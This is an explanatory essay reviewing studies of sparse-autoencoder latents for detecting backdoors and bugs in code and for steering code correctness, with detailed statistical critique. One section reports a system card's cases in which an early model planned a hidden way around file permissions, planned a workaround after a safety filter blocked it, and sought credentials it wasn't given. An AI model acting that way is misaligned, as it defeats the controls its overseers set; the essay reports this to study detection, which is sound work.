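The largest dictionary is 32 times the size of the smallest but reaches concepts only about 11 times rarer. If, for illustration, uncommented secret-password checks appeared once in 100 million tokens, a dictionary would need around 100 million live latents to be likely to have one for them. That is about eight times as many as the largest dictionary had.

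The model may still recognize something that has no latent. Claude 3 Sonnet could list all of London's boroughs, but Templeton and colleagues found latents for only about 60% of them in the largest dictionary. They also suggest that latents for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together be enough to identify New York City. Similarly, a password check, a fixed string and an early `return True` might each activate a separate latent, and only the combination would suggest a backdoor. A classifier trained on many latents could learn that combination.

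Applying this rule to code faults involves some guesswork. *Scaling Monosemanticity* counted how often each concept appeared by searching for its name, but no search string finds disguised backdoors, so their frequency is hard to estimate. The study also couldn't separate the effect of the model's training text from that of the dictionary's, because the two were very similar. If the dictionary's text determines which latents form, training it on more backdoored code could produce the missing latent. If the model saw too few examples to represent the fault, a larger dictionary wouldn't help.

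### Evidence from hidden behavior

No published study appears to have tested dictionary latents on concealed malicious code. The closest later evidence is in Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a much more capable model than Claude 3 Sonnet. Anthropic trained a new dictionary on Mythos Preview and used it to examine transcripts in which the model had misbehaved.

In one internal coding session, an early version of the model lacked permission to edit certain files and planned a hidden way around the restriction. Latents associated with backdoors, vulnerabilities and malware were active as it wrote the plan, so they don't respond only to other people's discussions of backdoors. But the model's own text described the approach as "sneaky", and its context already included the aim of the plan, which are clues that a reviewer reading a stranger's code doesn't have.

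In another session, a safety filter stopped the model from putting a dangerous setting into a script. The model then planned a workaround, and latents for evasion and secrecy fired while it wrote the plan, although the text mentioned neither. This is better evidence that a latent can detect concealment that the text doesn't mention. But the filter had just blocked the model, and the model had agreed that the block was right, so the latents may have been reacting to that exchange.

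Anthropic also scanned transcripts from the model's training for unusually high activations of chosen latents. It had to discard groups of transcripts in which a latent fired because the model was reading about the concept or writing fiction about it. A code auditor would face the same problem with comments and documentation. The company presents the flagged transcripts as case studies and does not report precision or recall.

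The Mythos results also complicate the clamping evidence. Anthropic found a latent labeled "unsafe and risky code" in a session where the model was searching for credentials it hadn't been given. Raising the latent often made the model stop, flag the task as unsafe and refuse to continue. In some other settings, moderate increases in latents of this kind made misbehavior more common, and refusals predominated only at higher strengths. Anthropic attributes this to the latents representing both the risky action and a sense that it is bad. Claude 3 Sonnet, by contrast, wrote worse code when researchers raised its unsafe code latent. The two results don't contradict each other, because the models, dictionaries and tasks all differ, but they show that a latent's label doesn't predict what raising it will do.

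Some papers use similar terms for a different problem. *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (2026), for example, uses dictionary latents to find backdoored models, not backdoors in code. Tools that find backdoors in code mostly analyze or run the program. *ROSA* (2025) presents a tool based on fuzzing, which means running a program on large numbers of generated inputs and watching for odd behavior. It also describes an older tool, WEASEL, that looks for hidden commands and hard-coded passwords, like the one in the login function, in server software.

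The nearest test of language models examines their written answers. *An Evaluation of Large Language Models for Detection of Malicious Python Packages* (2026) gave 13 models 370 malicious and 3,700 benign packages from PyPI, the public repository of Python software. The models also had to identify which lines made a package malicious, and they reported signs of malice that weren't there. The paper recommends using the models to flag packages for human review, not to explain what a malicious package does.

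The same 4,070 packages could be used to test a backdoor latent. Flagging every package would give an F1 of only 0.17. If a latent caught 80% of the malicious packages and wrongly flagged 10% of the benign ones, a reviewer would have 296 malicious and 370 benign packages to check.

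## Latents that predict and change code correctness in Gemma 2

Templeton and colleagues showed single outputs from Claude 3 Sonnet and gave no success rates. Tahimic and Cheng reported success rates in an October 2025 study of Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model from 2024 that anyone can download. They looked for latents that separate the programming problems the model solves from the ones it gets wrong, then used those latents to predict failures and to change the code the model writes.

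### A prediction made before the code exists

The problems come from Mostly Basic Python Problems (MBPP), a benchmark of about 1,000 short exercises with three tests each. One exercise asks for the path through a grid of numbers that has the smallest sum. The prompt contains the description, the three tests and a line reading `# Solution:`, after which the model writes its program. Tahimic and Cheng ran the model at temperature 0, where it always picks the most likely next token, and counted a program as correct if it passed all three tests. Gemma 2 2B solved 29.9% of the problems.

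They took the activations at the last token of the prompt in all 26 layers and used the Gemma Scope dictionaries to turn them into latents. The model has not written any code at that point, so the "incorrect" latent can't be detecting a bug. It indicates only that the model will probably fail, which might help someone decide how closely to check Gemma's own answer.

### How Tahimic and Cheng chose the latents

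They used half of the problems to select latents, 10% to set thresholds and steering strengths, and the remaining 40% for testing. They threw out every latent that fired on more than 2% of a sample of general text, since those mostly track ordinary language. They then ranked the rest in two ways, one for prediction and one for steering.

For prediction they used a t-statistic, which compares how strongly a latent fires on problems the model fails with how strongly it fires on problems it solves, relative to the spread:

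```
t_incorrect = (mean_wrong − mean_right)
              / √(sd_right² / N_right + sd_wrong² / N_wrong)
```

The "correct" version swaps the two means. A large value requires the latent's average activation to differ between the two kinds of problem, but the latent may still fire on both.

For steering they wanted something closer to a switch, so they compared how often a latent fires at all:

```
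s_correct = (share of solved problems where it fires)
            − (share of failed problems where it fires)
```

A perfect switch would score 1. The search over all layers produced four latents:

| Purpose | Layer | Latent | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predict correct code | 16 | 14439 | t = 5.09 |
| Predict incorrect code | 19 | 5441 | t = 5.68 |
| Steer toward correct code | 16 | 11225 | separation 0.221 |
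| Steer toward incorrect code | 25 | 2853 | separation 0.201 |

These scores are less impressive than they look because each is the best of close to half a million latents. The dictionaries are about eight times as wide as the model's 2,304-entry activation vector and cover 26 layers. Even if no latent carried information about correctness, the best t-statistic would still be around 4.6 by chance.

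The formula also tends to inflate t, because the means and standard deviations cover only the problems where the latent fires, while N counts all the problems. If a latent fires on a quarter of the problems in each group, the formula halves the standard error and doubles t.

The latents fall far short of cleanly separating solved problems from failed ones. A separation score of 0.221 could mean, for instance, that the latent fires on 40% of solved problems and 18% of failed ones.

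### What an F1 of 0.821 is worth here

On the test problems, the latent for incorrect code reached an F1 of 0.821, with a precision of 0.703 and a recall of 0.985. The latent for correct code reached an F1 of only 0.504, with a precision of 0.362 and a recall of 0.828. The AUROC was about 0.6 for both. Tahimic and Cheng conclude that the model represents errors as detectable anomalies but has no matching representation of correctness, and that the latent for incorrect code could be used to flag programs for developers to review.

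However, the model fails 70.1% of the problems, so flagging every problem as a failure would score 2 × 0.701 / 1.701, or 0.824, which is very slightly better than the latent's score.

Whole numbers make this easier to see. The published rates all fit a test set of 388 problems, of which the model solved 116 and failed 272. Working backwards from precision and recall gives these counts:

| | "Incorrect" latent | Flag all as failures | "Correct" latent | Flag all as successes |
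|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rightly flagged | 268 | 272 | 96 | 116 |
| Wrongly flagged | 113 | 116 | 169 | 272 |
| Missed | 4 | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| F1 | 0.821 | 0.824 | 0.504 | 0.460 |
| MCC | 0.04 | 0 | 0.20 | 0 |

The "incorrect" latent flags 381 of the 388 problems, including 113 of the 116 that the model solves. Four of the seven problems it doesn't flag are failures. A developer who reviewed only the flagged programs would review 98% of them and find faults at almost exactly the same rate as by picking programs at random.

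Tahimic and Cheng don't specify which score they used to set the threshold. If it was F1, that would explain why such a weak latent flags nearly everything.

The claimed asymmetry also mostly disappears. Because failures are common and successes are rare, the same uninformative rule scores 0.824 on failures and 0.460 on successes. That gap of 0.36 is slightly larger than the 0.32 gap between the two latents. At the published thresholds, the "correct" latent is more informative, with an MCC of 0.20 against 0.04 for the other. This doesn't establish the opposite asymmetry, because the MCC depends on the threshold and the two latents have similar AUROCs.

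The "correct" latent would even be a better error detector, if low activation were treated as a sign of failure. It stays below its threshold on 123 problems, and the model fails 103 of those, or 84%. A reviewer who checked only these programs would catch 38% of the failures. The detector is still weak, but failures are more common among the programs it flags.

The AUROC of about 0.6 suggests that both latents carry some signal, but that signal may only reflect prompt length. In *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation*, Di Cicco (2026) gave Qwen3-4B 444 harder problems from the LiveCodeBench benchmark and found that prompt length alone predicted failure with an AUROC of 0.657. That figure doesn't carry over directly, because the model and the problems differ and MBPP prompts probably vary less in length. Still, without a comparison with prompt length,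 we can't tell whether a latent with an AUROC of 0.6 tracks anything more.

Di Cicco's results also show that the signal at the same position can be much stronger. A linear probe on the full activation vector at the last prompt token reached 0.881, and 0.842 after he removed the part that prompt length could explain. So it seems that a model's activations before it writes code can predict whether the code will be correct. The Gemma result may be weak because it uses only one latent, though only a dense probe on the same MBPP problems could confirm that.

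### What the latents seem to represent

Tahimic and Cheng interpreted the latents by listing the tokens that each direction makes more likely. For the "incorrect" latent, these are mostly forms of "none" and "None", together with the Japanese word for "none", a Polish adjective and the string "SourceChecksum". They think this latent detects anomalies such as null values but hasn't fully separated unrelated concepts. For the "correct" latent, the tokens include word fragments, the digits "4141" and strings of repeated Arabic letters. They describe this latent as responding to formatting.

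These lists show what a latent pushes the model to write, but not what makes it fire. A latent could promote the word "None" because the model is about to write a function that returns nothing useful, which would make it a sensible predictor of failure. It could equally have been selected by chance. Reading the prompts on which the latent fires most strongly would help to decide between these explanations.

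### Higher temperature raises F1 without improving the detector

Tahimic and Cheng repeated the detection test at temperatures from 0 to 1.4. As temperature rises, the model picks less likely tokens more often. The F1 of the "incorrect" latent rose from 0.821 to 0.986, which they take to mean that anomalies stay detectable however random the sampling is.

But temperature only affects the tokens the model samples after the prompt. The latent's activation at the last prompt token is the same at 0 and at 1.4, so the detector's output can't have changed unless its threshold did. The labels changed, because a small model sampling at 1.4 writes a lot of broken code. Flagging every program as incorrect would give an F1 of 0.986 if the model failed about 97% of the time, which is plausible at that setting. Correct programs also become scarce, which would explain why the F1 of the "correct" latent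 fell.

The test on the instruction-tuned version of Gemma 2 2B, which passes 38.4% of the problems, has the same problem. The dictionaries come from the base model, so their latents may not work on this version. The "incorrect" latent had an F1 of 0.772, and Tahimic and Cheng treat a value above 0.75 as reliable. But because 61.6% of the answers fail, flagging every answer as incorrect would give 0.762. The drop from 0.821 on the base model to 0.772 therefore mostly reflects a lower failure rate. The result offers little evidence that the latent detects incorrect code, and so little evidence that such detection transferred from the base model.

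### Steering toward correct code

Steering is a separate question, and a latent that predicts poorly might still change the output in a useful way. Tahimic and Cheng added the direction of latent 11225 to the activations with a strength of 29. One problem asked for the number of times each character appears in a string. Without steering, the model wrote this:

```python
def char_frequency(string):
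    return dict.fromkeys(string, 0)
```

This returns zero for every character. With steering, it wrote a loop that goes through the string and counts, which passes.

Over the whole test set, steering fixed 4.04% of the wrong programs and broke 14.66% of the correct ones. Because the model gets more problems wrong than right, the two percentages apply to groups of different sizes:

```
fixed:   0.0404 × 272 = 11 programs
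broken:  0.1466 × 116 = 17 programs
net:     11 − 17      = −6 programs, or −1.5 points
```

The pass rate falls from 29.9% to 28.4%. This drop could be due to chance, because if fixes and breaks were equally likely, a split at least as uneven as 11 to 17 would occur about a third of the time.

Tahimic and Cheng describe the corrections as statistically significant, with p below 0.001. They compared their steering with no steering and with steering along a control latent. The first comparison shows almost nothing, because at temperature 0 the unsteered model writes the same program every time, so its correction rate is exactly zero and any fix exceeds it. The control comparison matters more, but the control is one latent in layer 1, while the steering latent is in layer 16. Activations can have quite different sizes in different parts of a model, so a push of 29 may have a much stronger effect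 in one layer than in another. For this reason, *COMPASS* (2026), a method that steers attention heads toward correct answers, measures each push in standard deviations of that head's activations. Several random latents from layer 16 would have made a better control.

The choice of strength also worked against the pass rate. Tahimic and Cheng picked 29 because it fixed the most wrong programs in their calibration set, without counting the correct programs it broke. If they had optimized for pass rate, they might have picked a lower strength, or zero.

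In the instruction-tuned model, the same latent at the same strength fixed 2.93% of wrong programs, or 7 of 239 on the 388 problems. The paper reports no breakage rate for this model. Steering would help overall only if it broke fewer than 7 of the 149 correct programs (4.7%), about a third of the base model's breakage rate.

### Steering toward incorrect code produces eights

For latent 2853, which should have made code worse, Tahimic and Cheng looked for a strength that would break working programs while keeping them looking similar. The search ended at 287, ten times the other strength. Steering turned one test program, which had correctly computed the volume of a sphere, into repetitions of the digit 8. Nearly all the tokens that the latent promotes are versions of "eight". The control latent also did substantial damage at this strength.

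They conclude that the separation score failed to find a direction for incorrect code. The selected direction's position in the model helps to explain the repetition. It is in layer 25, which is the last layer because Gemma Scope numbers them from 0. Anything added there affects the choice of the next token almost directly, since no later layers can use it in a computation. Adding a fixed direction at that point makes the same few words more likely at every step, and if the addition is large enough, the model repeats them indefinitely.

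The latent itself could have been selected by chance. On half the benchmark, the model solves roughly 150 problems and fails roughly 350. For a latent that fires on about half of the prompts, a 0.2 difference in firing rate is about four standard errors, and a search through enough latents will find a few differences that large by chance.

### Removing a direction from the weights

The last causal test removes a direction permanently. Weight orthogonalization edits every matrix that writes into the model's activations, so that none of them can write anything along the chosen direction d, which has length 1:

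```
W_new = W − W dᵀ d
```

When Tahimic and Cheng removed the "correct" steering latent this way, 83.6% of the previously correct programs became incorrect, compared with 19.0% for the control latent. When they removed the "incorrect" steering latent, 2.2% of the wrong programs became correct, compared with 5.5% for the control. The table gives these results as counts, next to the steering result.

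| Intervention | Wrong programs fixed, of 272 | Correct programs broken, of 116 |
|---|---|---|
| Add the "correct" steering latent | 11 | 17 |
| Remove the "correct" steering latent | not reported | 97 |
| Remove the "incorrect" steering latent | 6 | not reported |
| Remove the control latent | 15 | 22 |

Breaking 97 programs instead of 22 is a large effect and the clearest result in the study. Tahimic and Cheng take it to mean that the latent is necessary for generating correct code, but the broken outputs suggest that the model may need it to write Python at all. Working functions turned into comments or empty strings. The comments were often relevant to the task, so the model seems to have identified the problem but failed to start writing code. The same latent promotes spaces, tabs and comment marks, which structure a Python file. Removing something the model needs to write any Python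 would break nearly every correct program, and would reveal little about what separates correct programs from wrong ones. To distinguish the two explanations, one would have to count how many of the broken outputs were still runnable Python with a mistake in it.

The bottom row casts doubt on the steering result. Removing an unrelated latent from layer 1 fixed 15 wrong programs and broke 22 correct ones, while steering toward correctness fixed 11 and broke 17. The two interventions differ, since the first edits all the weights and the second changes the activations at a single layer. Even so, arbitrarily disturbing the model seems to repair about one failed program in twenty. Some failed programs are presumably close to working, and a small disturbance is enough to make the model write a different attempt. Steering's 4% repair rate is hard to distinguish from this effect.

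### Attention to the test cases

Tahimic and Cheng also measured how steering changes the model's attention, the mechanism by which one token draws on information from earlier ones. At the layer they steered, they added up the attention from the prompt's last token to each of three parts of the prompt (the description, the tests and the `# Solution:` line), then compared each part's share before and after steering.

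Steering toward correct code raised the test cases' share of attention by 14.60 percentage points, and steering toward incorrect code lowered it by 12.69. The description's share fell by less than 8 points in both cases. Steering toward incorrect code raised the share of the `# Solution:` line by 17.54 points. The paper concludes that successful code generation depends on attending to the tests, and recommends that prompt writers put concrete test examples ahead of long descriptions.

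The attention data don't establish that the advice is good, though it may well be, since an MBPP test contains the function's name and the form of its arguments, and a program that gets either wrong will fail. The "correct" steering that raised attention to the tests broke more programs than it fixed, and the "incorrect" figures come from a model that was writing eights. Shortening the descriptions or adding more tests, and then counting the passes, would test the advice directly.

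### Steering only when the model is likely to fail

Since constant steering breaks working programs, Tahimic and Cheng propose using the "incorrect" latent to trigger steering only on problems the model would probably fail. They don't test this, but its effect can be estimated from the published numbers.

Steering gains when the fixes outweigh the breaks. If P is the share of real failures among the problems that get steered, and steering fixes and breaks programs at the same rates whichever problems one selects, then it helps only when

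```
P × 0.0404 > (1 − P) × 0.1466,   that is, P > 0.784
```

The "incorrect" latent has a precision of 0.703 at its threshold, which is below that line and only slightly above the 0.701 obtained without selection. The estimates below apply the same rates to four ways of choosing which problems to steer.

| Steer on | Failed problems included | Solved problems included | Expected net change |
|---|---|---|---|
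| Every problem | 272 | 116 | −6.0 programs |
| Problems the "incorrect" latent flags | 268 | 113 | −5.7 programs |
| Problems where the "correct" latent is silent | 103 | 20 | +1.2 programs |
| Only real failures | 272 | 0 | +11.0 programs |

Using the proposed trigger would save about a third of a program. Triggering when the "correct" latent is inactive does better, but it adds only 0.3 points to the pass rate. That gain was calculated after the fact on the test set, so the real gain could easily be zero.

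A better trigger could change the sign, and Di Cicco's probe suggests that better triggers exist. But even a perfect one would add only 11 programs, raising the pass rate from 29.9% to 32.7%. A perfect trigger would probably come from running the tests, and anyone who had run them could then ask the model to try again. Di Cicco did that with Qwen3-4B, giving it the error message and its earlier code, and the first retry fixed 14 of 266 failures, or 5.3%. That is a different model on harder problems, but it shows that a 4% repair rate is not hard to match.

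### One repaired binary search

Several studies from 2026 examined whether steering can correct code. In *CodeCircuit*, He, Zhao and colleagues (2026) analyzed the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 2B line by line as it wrote code for MBPP. They used transcoders, which are similar to sparse autoencoders but learn to reproduce what one block of a layer computes instead of reconstructing activations. For each line of code, they built an attribution graph showing which latents contributed to the model's next word and by how much. They then trained a classifier on summary features of the graph, such as the number of active latents and how densely they connect.

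The classifier separated wrong lines from right ones with an AUROC of 0.80 in Python, 0.72 in C++ and 0.68 in Java, while scores based on the model's confidence stayed between about 0.43 and 0.58. GPT-4o labeled each line, so some labels may be wrong. At a threshold that caught 95% of the wrong Python lines, the classifier also flagged 78% of the correct ones. It transferred poorly between languages, although He and colleagues describe the transfer as robust. When trained on C++ and tested on Python, it scored 0.53, barely above the 0.51 of a simple confidence score.

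They also fixed a bug in a binary search that the model wrote to find where a number belongs in a sorted list. The model used the update `high = mid`, which changes nothing when `low` and `high` meet on an element larger than the target, so the loop never ends. They used the graph to trace the bug to one latent in the middle layers, which they interpreted as a tendency to match greedily. When they set this latent to zero and regenerated the code, the model wrote the correct update, `high = mid - 1`.

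This comes closer to fixing a specific fault than anything in Tahimic and Cheng's study, because He and colleagues traced the wrong line to a latent and their intervention changed that line. But it is a single case. He and colleagues mention other successes from turning latents up, but they don't count how many attempts failed, how many correct programs the same change would break, or how often zeroing a random latent at that point would have produced the right line.

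### Counting repairs against random latents

Vasson, Ognev and colleagues (2026), in *Do LMs Know What Variables Do?*, studied latents for the roles that variables play, such as accumulating a total or keeping the best value seen so far. They steered Gemma 2 2B and two Gemma 3 models with these latents on MBPP and, as a control, compared each latent with ten random latents from the same layer.

In Gemma 2 2B and the smaller Gemma 3 model, steering took only 8 of 292 cases from failing to passing, and these came from six distinct problems. Some of the repairs look convincing. In one, the model had written a stub that returned 0, and steering with a "best value so far" latent turned it into a working search for the most frequent item. But two of the repaired programs, for the volume of a cuboid and for a product divided by a length, didn't contain the variable role that the latent was supposed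 to add. Vasson and colleagues also drew six cases at random, and all six failed their tests.

Removing latents was more destructive. In Gemma 2 2B, removing the role latents made the role disappear from 41 of 91 programs, but only 2 of those 41 still passed. Removing the "best value so far" latent cut the pass rate by 29 points and suppressed the role only as well as the best random control. This is a reason to read the 83.6% figure cautiously, because a latent can be needed for producing working code without having much to do with the concept in its name. Across all the models, programs that changed role and passed were 0.9 to 3.7 points more common than with random latents, and every confidence interval included zero.

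Vasson and colleagues then used calibration to set the steering strength, which could be zero and could lower correctness by at most five points. The calibrated strength was zero in 10 of 11 combinations of model and role. Tahimic and Cheng's search had no such limit on lost correctness.

### Dense directions give mixed results

Dictionaries may be the obstacle, and a direction computed directly from correct and incorrect programs may steer better. The evidence from 2026 is mixed. *Interpreting Code Correctness in Language Models through Activation Steering* reports that adding such a direction raised the pass rate on MBPP+, a version of the benchmark with more tests, by up to 15.6% in a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Coder model and 11.0% in a 7-billion-parameter one. These gains are much larger than any reported from a latent. Subtracting the direction lowered the pass rate by up to 12.9%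 and 11.7%, respectively.

Miglani, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *A Heckler in the Hidden State*, got the opposite result on the same benchmark with diffusion models, which fill in a masked program over several passes instead of writing it from left to right. Their probes distinguished passing programs from failing ones in all six models. But steering one of them, DiffuCoder, toward "passing" lowered its pass rate from 0.433 to 0.388, while random directions of the same size left it at 0.429 on average. Steering toward "failing" lowered it to 0.298. Diffusion models may respond to steering differently, so this doesn't contradict the Qwen result outright.

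Miglani and colleagues suggest that a general correctness label may be too coarse to guide repairs. One failing program needs a different boundary condition, another lacks an update, and a third uses the wrong algorithm. Averaging over programs labeled "fails" doesn't show how to fix any one of them. Breaking a working program is easier, since almost any large disturbance can do it. This would explain the uneven results in Gemma 2, and it fits the binary search case, where the researchers targeted one particular mistake.

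How researchers choose which latents to steer may matter just as much. Tahimic and Cheng ranked latents by when they fire, but a latent can fire on the right prompts without having a direction that produces the right code. *Steering LLMs?* (2026), which argues that sparse autoencoders can beat simple steering baselines, distinguishes the encoder's role in detection from the decoder's role in generation. In *Interpreting and Steering for Safe and Correct Code Generation*, Yan and Yao (2026) found a similar difference between prediction and effect when they studied insecure code in Llama 3.1 8B. The attention heads whose outputs best predicted whether code was safe were not the ones whose removal changed the model's preference for safe code, and the two rankings were almost uncorrelated.

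Yan and Yao therefore chose heads by the effect of removing them. For correctness, they computed a dense direction from about 400 pairs of programs per type of vulnerability. Each pair had one program that worked and one that didn't, and neither had detectable security flaws. Adding this direction together with a separate safety direction raised functional correctness, as judged by GPT-4.1, by 7.5% on average over the unsteered model. The safety direction alone tended to reduce correctness.

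## Detecting buggy Java functions from dictionary latents

Tahimic and Cheng took their readings before Gemma had written any code, so their latents could only predict a failure. An auditor needs to detect bugs in finished code that somebody else wrote. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful for Java Function Bug Detection?*, posted by Melo, Mamede and colleagues in May 2025, tests whether latents can do this. They ran existing Java functions through two language models and trained a classifier on the latents. They report an F1 of up to 0.89 and describe the result as the first empirical evidence that sparse autoencoders can detect bugs from a pretrained model's activations. The study is not among the first author's conference papers listed up to May 2026 on Researchr's *Rui Melo* page.

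### From a pair of functions to a verdict

The data are pairs of buggy and fixed functions from three collections. Defects4J supplies 488 pairs from real bugs in open-source Java projects, and GitBug-Java supplies 90 from more recent bugs. The other 162 come from short programming exercises in a Java version of HumanEval, where researchers inserted the bugs. Each pair has one function of each kind, so the base rate is 50%.

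This made-up function shows what a pair looks like:

```java
static int sum(int[] a) {
    int total = 0;
    for (int i = 0; i <= a.length; i++) {   // fixed version: i < a.length
        total += a[i];
    }
    return total;
}
```

The loop runs one step too far and reads past the end of the array. The buggy and correct versions differ by a single character, so a detector has to distinguish two nearly identical functions.

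Each function goes through GPT-2 Small, an OpenAI model from 2019, or through Gemma 2 2B. At each layer, a public dictionary turns the activations into latents. There are far too many latents for a few hundred training functions, so Melo and colleagues keep only the top K. They rank latent j by how much its activation differs within the N pairs, on average, ignoring the sign:

```
score_j = (1/N) × Σ | f_j(buggy_i) − f_j(fixed_i) |
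```

The surviving latents are the inputs to a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees. Each tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests, such as whether latent 12 is above 0.7, and then classifies the function as buggy or sound. The trees differ because each is trained on a different random sample of the functions, and its tests are chosen from random subsets of the latents.

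The language model and the dictionary work without "task-specific supervision", as the abstract says of the method, but the ranking requires knowing which functions form a pair, and the forest is trained on the labels.

### An absolute difference rewards any edit

A small example shows a flaw in the ranking rule. Suppose there are two latents and four pairs of buggy and fixed functions. Latent A is weakly active on every buggy function and inactive on every fixed one. Latent B activates on `if` statements, which some fixes add and others remove.

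| Pair | A, buggy | A, fixed | B, buggy | B, fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 6 | 3 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 6 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 5 | 2 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 5 |
| Mean absolute difference | 1 | | 3 | |
| Mean signed difference | +1 | | 0 | |

Latent B has the higher score and would be chosen first, but it takes the values 2, 3, 5 and 6 on both the buggy and the fixed functions, so its value alone does not distinguish them. Latent A ranks lower even though it separates the two groups perfectly.

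The rule therefore selects latents that change when someone edits the code, whether their activations rise or fall. It also favors latents with large activations, because it does not divide by their spread. The t-statistic that Tahimic and Cheng used divides by the spread and keeps the sign of the change.

The random forest can partly correct this problem. It learns from the labels which direction matters, and it can ignore a latent like B or use it only in combination with others. But it cannot use a latent that the ranking left out.

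### Scores against the floor

Melo and colleagues split the functions at random, 80% for training and 20% for testing. The table compares their best F1 on each dataset with two reference points. The first is 0.667, the F1 of a detector that flags every function in a balanced dataset. The second accounts for picking the best of 38 forests, one for each layer of GPT-2 Small (12) and Gemma (26). If all 38 guessed independently at random, the best would still score well above 0.5 on a small test set.

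| Dataset | Pairs | Test functions | Best F1 | Flag everything | Best of 38 coin-flippers, roughly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defects4J | 488 | 195 | 0.76 | 0.667 | 0.59 |
| GitBug-Java | 90 | 36 | 0.89 | 0.667 | 0.70 |
| HumanEval | 162 | 65 | 0.67 | 0.667 | 0.65 |

The HumanEval score is no better than flagging every function would achieve. The forest may still have learned something, because a forest trained on balanced data would not be expected to flag everything, and one that flagged half the functions and classified 67% correctly would get the same score. But the best of 38 classifiers guessing at random would also come close to that score.

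The Defects4J result is the most solid because it has the largest test set and its F1 of 0.76 is well above both reference points. On 100 buggy and 100 correct functions, that score could mean catching 76 bugs with 24 false alarms, or all 100 bugs with 63 false alarms. The first detector would save a reviewer much more reading than the second.

### Four mistakes on 36 functions

The headline F1 of 0.89 comes from the smallest dataset, which has 90 pairs, or 180 functions, so a test set of one fifth has 36. If 18 of the 36 are buggy, an F1 of 0.89 means four mistakes, for example two missed bugs and two false alarms. One more false alarm would lower the score to 0.86. With 32 of 36 functions classified correctly, the 95% confidence interval for accuracy is about 75% to 96%.

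That interval doesn't account for picking the best layer. If all 38 forests had a true accuracy of 75% and made independent errors, the chance that at least one would get 32 or more of the 36 right would be about 73%. In practice, forests from neighboring layers make many of the same mistakes, so the effect is smaller, but in the same direction. The 0.89 is too high to be luck alone, but it probably overstates what the same forest would score on new bugs.

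The study describes the split only as random, without specifying whether it kept pairs together. According to the readme of *SAE-Java-Bug-Detection*, the code that Melo released with the paper, a script generates the training indices before the pipeline selects any latents. That is the right order, but the readme doesn't specify whether each index stands for a pair or a single function. If it stands for a single function, about 80% of the test functions had the other function in their pair in the training set.

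Leaks of this kind normally inflate a score because the test set contains near-copies of training examples. Here, though, the two versions of a function have opposite labels. A forest that had memorized the buggy `sum` would tend to misclassify the fixed `sum` as buggy, so splitting pairs between the training and test sets could even have lowered the scores. Overlap between projects is a likelier source of inflation. Defects4J draws many bugs from each of a few projects, so a forest might learn patterns specific to one codebase that also appear in the test set. Holding out whole projects would remove both problems.

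### What the baselines leave out

Melo and colleagues compared the forests with a simple classifier on TF-IDF features and with two pretrained transformers that they fine-tuned on the same labels. TF-IDF features count how often each word appears in a function and give more weight to words that are rare elsewhere. The transformers were GraphCodeBERT, which was built for code and learns from the flow of data between variables, and ModernBERT, a general text model from 2024.

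The abstract reports that the latents "consistently" outperform the fine-tuned transformers, while the conclusion claims only that they do so on multiple datasets. The transformers are a weak baseline on GitBug-Java, because more than a hundred million weights are fine-tuned on 144 functions. A forest that uses a small set of latents is much better suited to so little data.

A more important missing comparison is with a linear probe trained on the raw activations of the same layer. The forest may do well because Gemma's activations contain information about bugs, in which case the dictionary adds nothing to the score. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) ran this kind of comparison on many classification tasks. In an update to their forum post on the work, Subhash Kantamneni and Josh Engels report that probes on latents did not consistently beat the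 baselines. Pooling the latents over many tokens helped, but a dense probe that learned which tokens to attend to removed most of the advantage. None of their results is about Java, but they make it unsafe to assume that the forest's score is due to the dictionary.

### Informative latents in layer 0

Some of the informative latents lie in layer 0, before the model has done much processing, which suggests that the forests rely partly on shallow information.

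According to Neuronpedia's *0-RES-JB* page, the layer 0 dictionary for GPT-2 Small has 24,576 latents and takes as input the activations before the model's first block. At that point, a token's vector is the sum of a fixed vector for the token and a fixed vector for its position, so it contains no information about other tokens. A latent's activation on the `<=` in `sum` therefore can't depend on `a.length` to its right or `i = 0` to its left. The activation would be the same in a correct loop that starts at 1 and runs to `i <= n`, if the `<=` is at the same position.

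For GPT-2, a layer 0 latent can therefore give the forest information only about which tokens a function contains and where they appear. If the forest uses a latent's average over the function, that average is close to a weighted word count, which TF-IDF already provides. If it uses only the last token, the latent's value depends on the closing brace and its position, and so effectively on the function's length. Either could separate buggy from fixed code to some extent, since repairs often add a check and make the function longer.

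That dictionary was also trained on web text, in passages of 128 tokens. A Java function can easily be longer, and after the first 128 tokens the dictionary's input includes position vectors that were absent from its training data.

The Gemma dictionaries read activations slightly later in the model, after a block, as Neuronpedia's *2-GEMMASCOPE-RES-16K* page records for layer 2. A layer 0 latent in Gemma therefore comes after one round of attention and could combine information from a few nearby tokens. That might be enough to recognize `<= a.length` as a phrase, but it is unlikely to be enough to detect a bug that depends on what another part of the function does.

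### Two latents up close

Besides scoring the forests, Melo and colleagues examined how latents 6111 and 1987 behave on individual tokens. They conclude from these cases that specific latents align with "semantically meaningful buggy patterns".

This part of the study is closest to what a code reviewer would want, because a latent that activates on a particular token points to a place in the code, while the forest only classifies the whole function. But with so many latents to choose from, some will match a few bugs by chance. For example, a latent for `<=` would activate on exactly the right token in the buggy `sum` and look like a detector of off-by-one errors, but a case study can't show how often it also activates on the many correct uses of `<=`.

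Melo found a case like this in a follow-up preprint on vulnerabilities in several programming languages. A later readme in the Java study's code repository, *Mechanistic Interpretability of Code LLMs*, summarizes the preprint. Latent 1797 turned out to detect the programming language rather than the vulnerability. Some types of flaw are much more common in some languages than in others, so a latent for C can look like a latent for memory errors.

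### Transfer between datasets

A forest that has learned something about bugs in general should also work on datasets it wasn't trained on. Melo and colleagues trained on each of the three datasets and tested on the others. Performance fell most when the target was HumanEval. On the other combinations, the latents were competitive with the transformers, and they outperformed the transformers when trained on HumanEval and tested on GitBug-Java. Gemma's latents transferred more consistently than GPT-2's, which Melo and colleagues think suggests that Gemma captures higher-level properties of the code. They acknowledge that the drop between some datasets is "non-trivial".

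The drop on HumanEval makes sense, since small exercises with planted bugs look very different from code in a large project. It also limits what the result means for auditing, because all three collections are in Java and most real audits would involve a bigger change in the kind of code.

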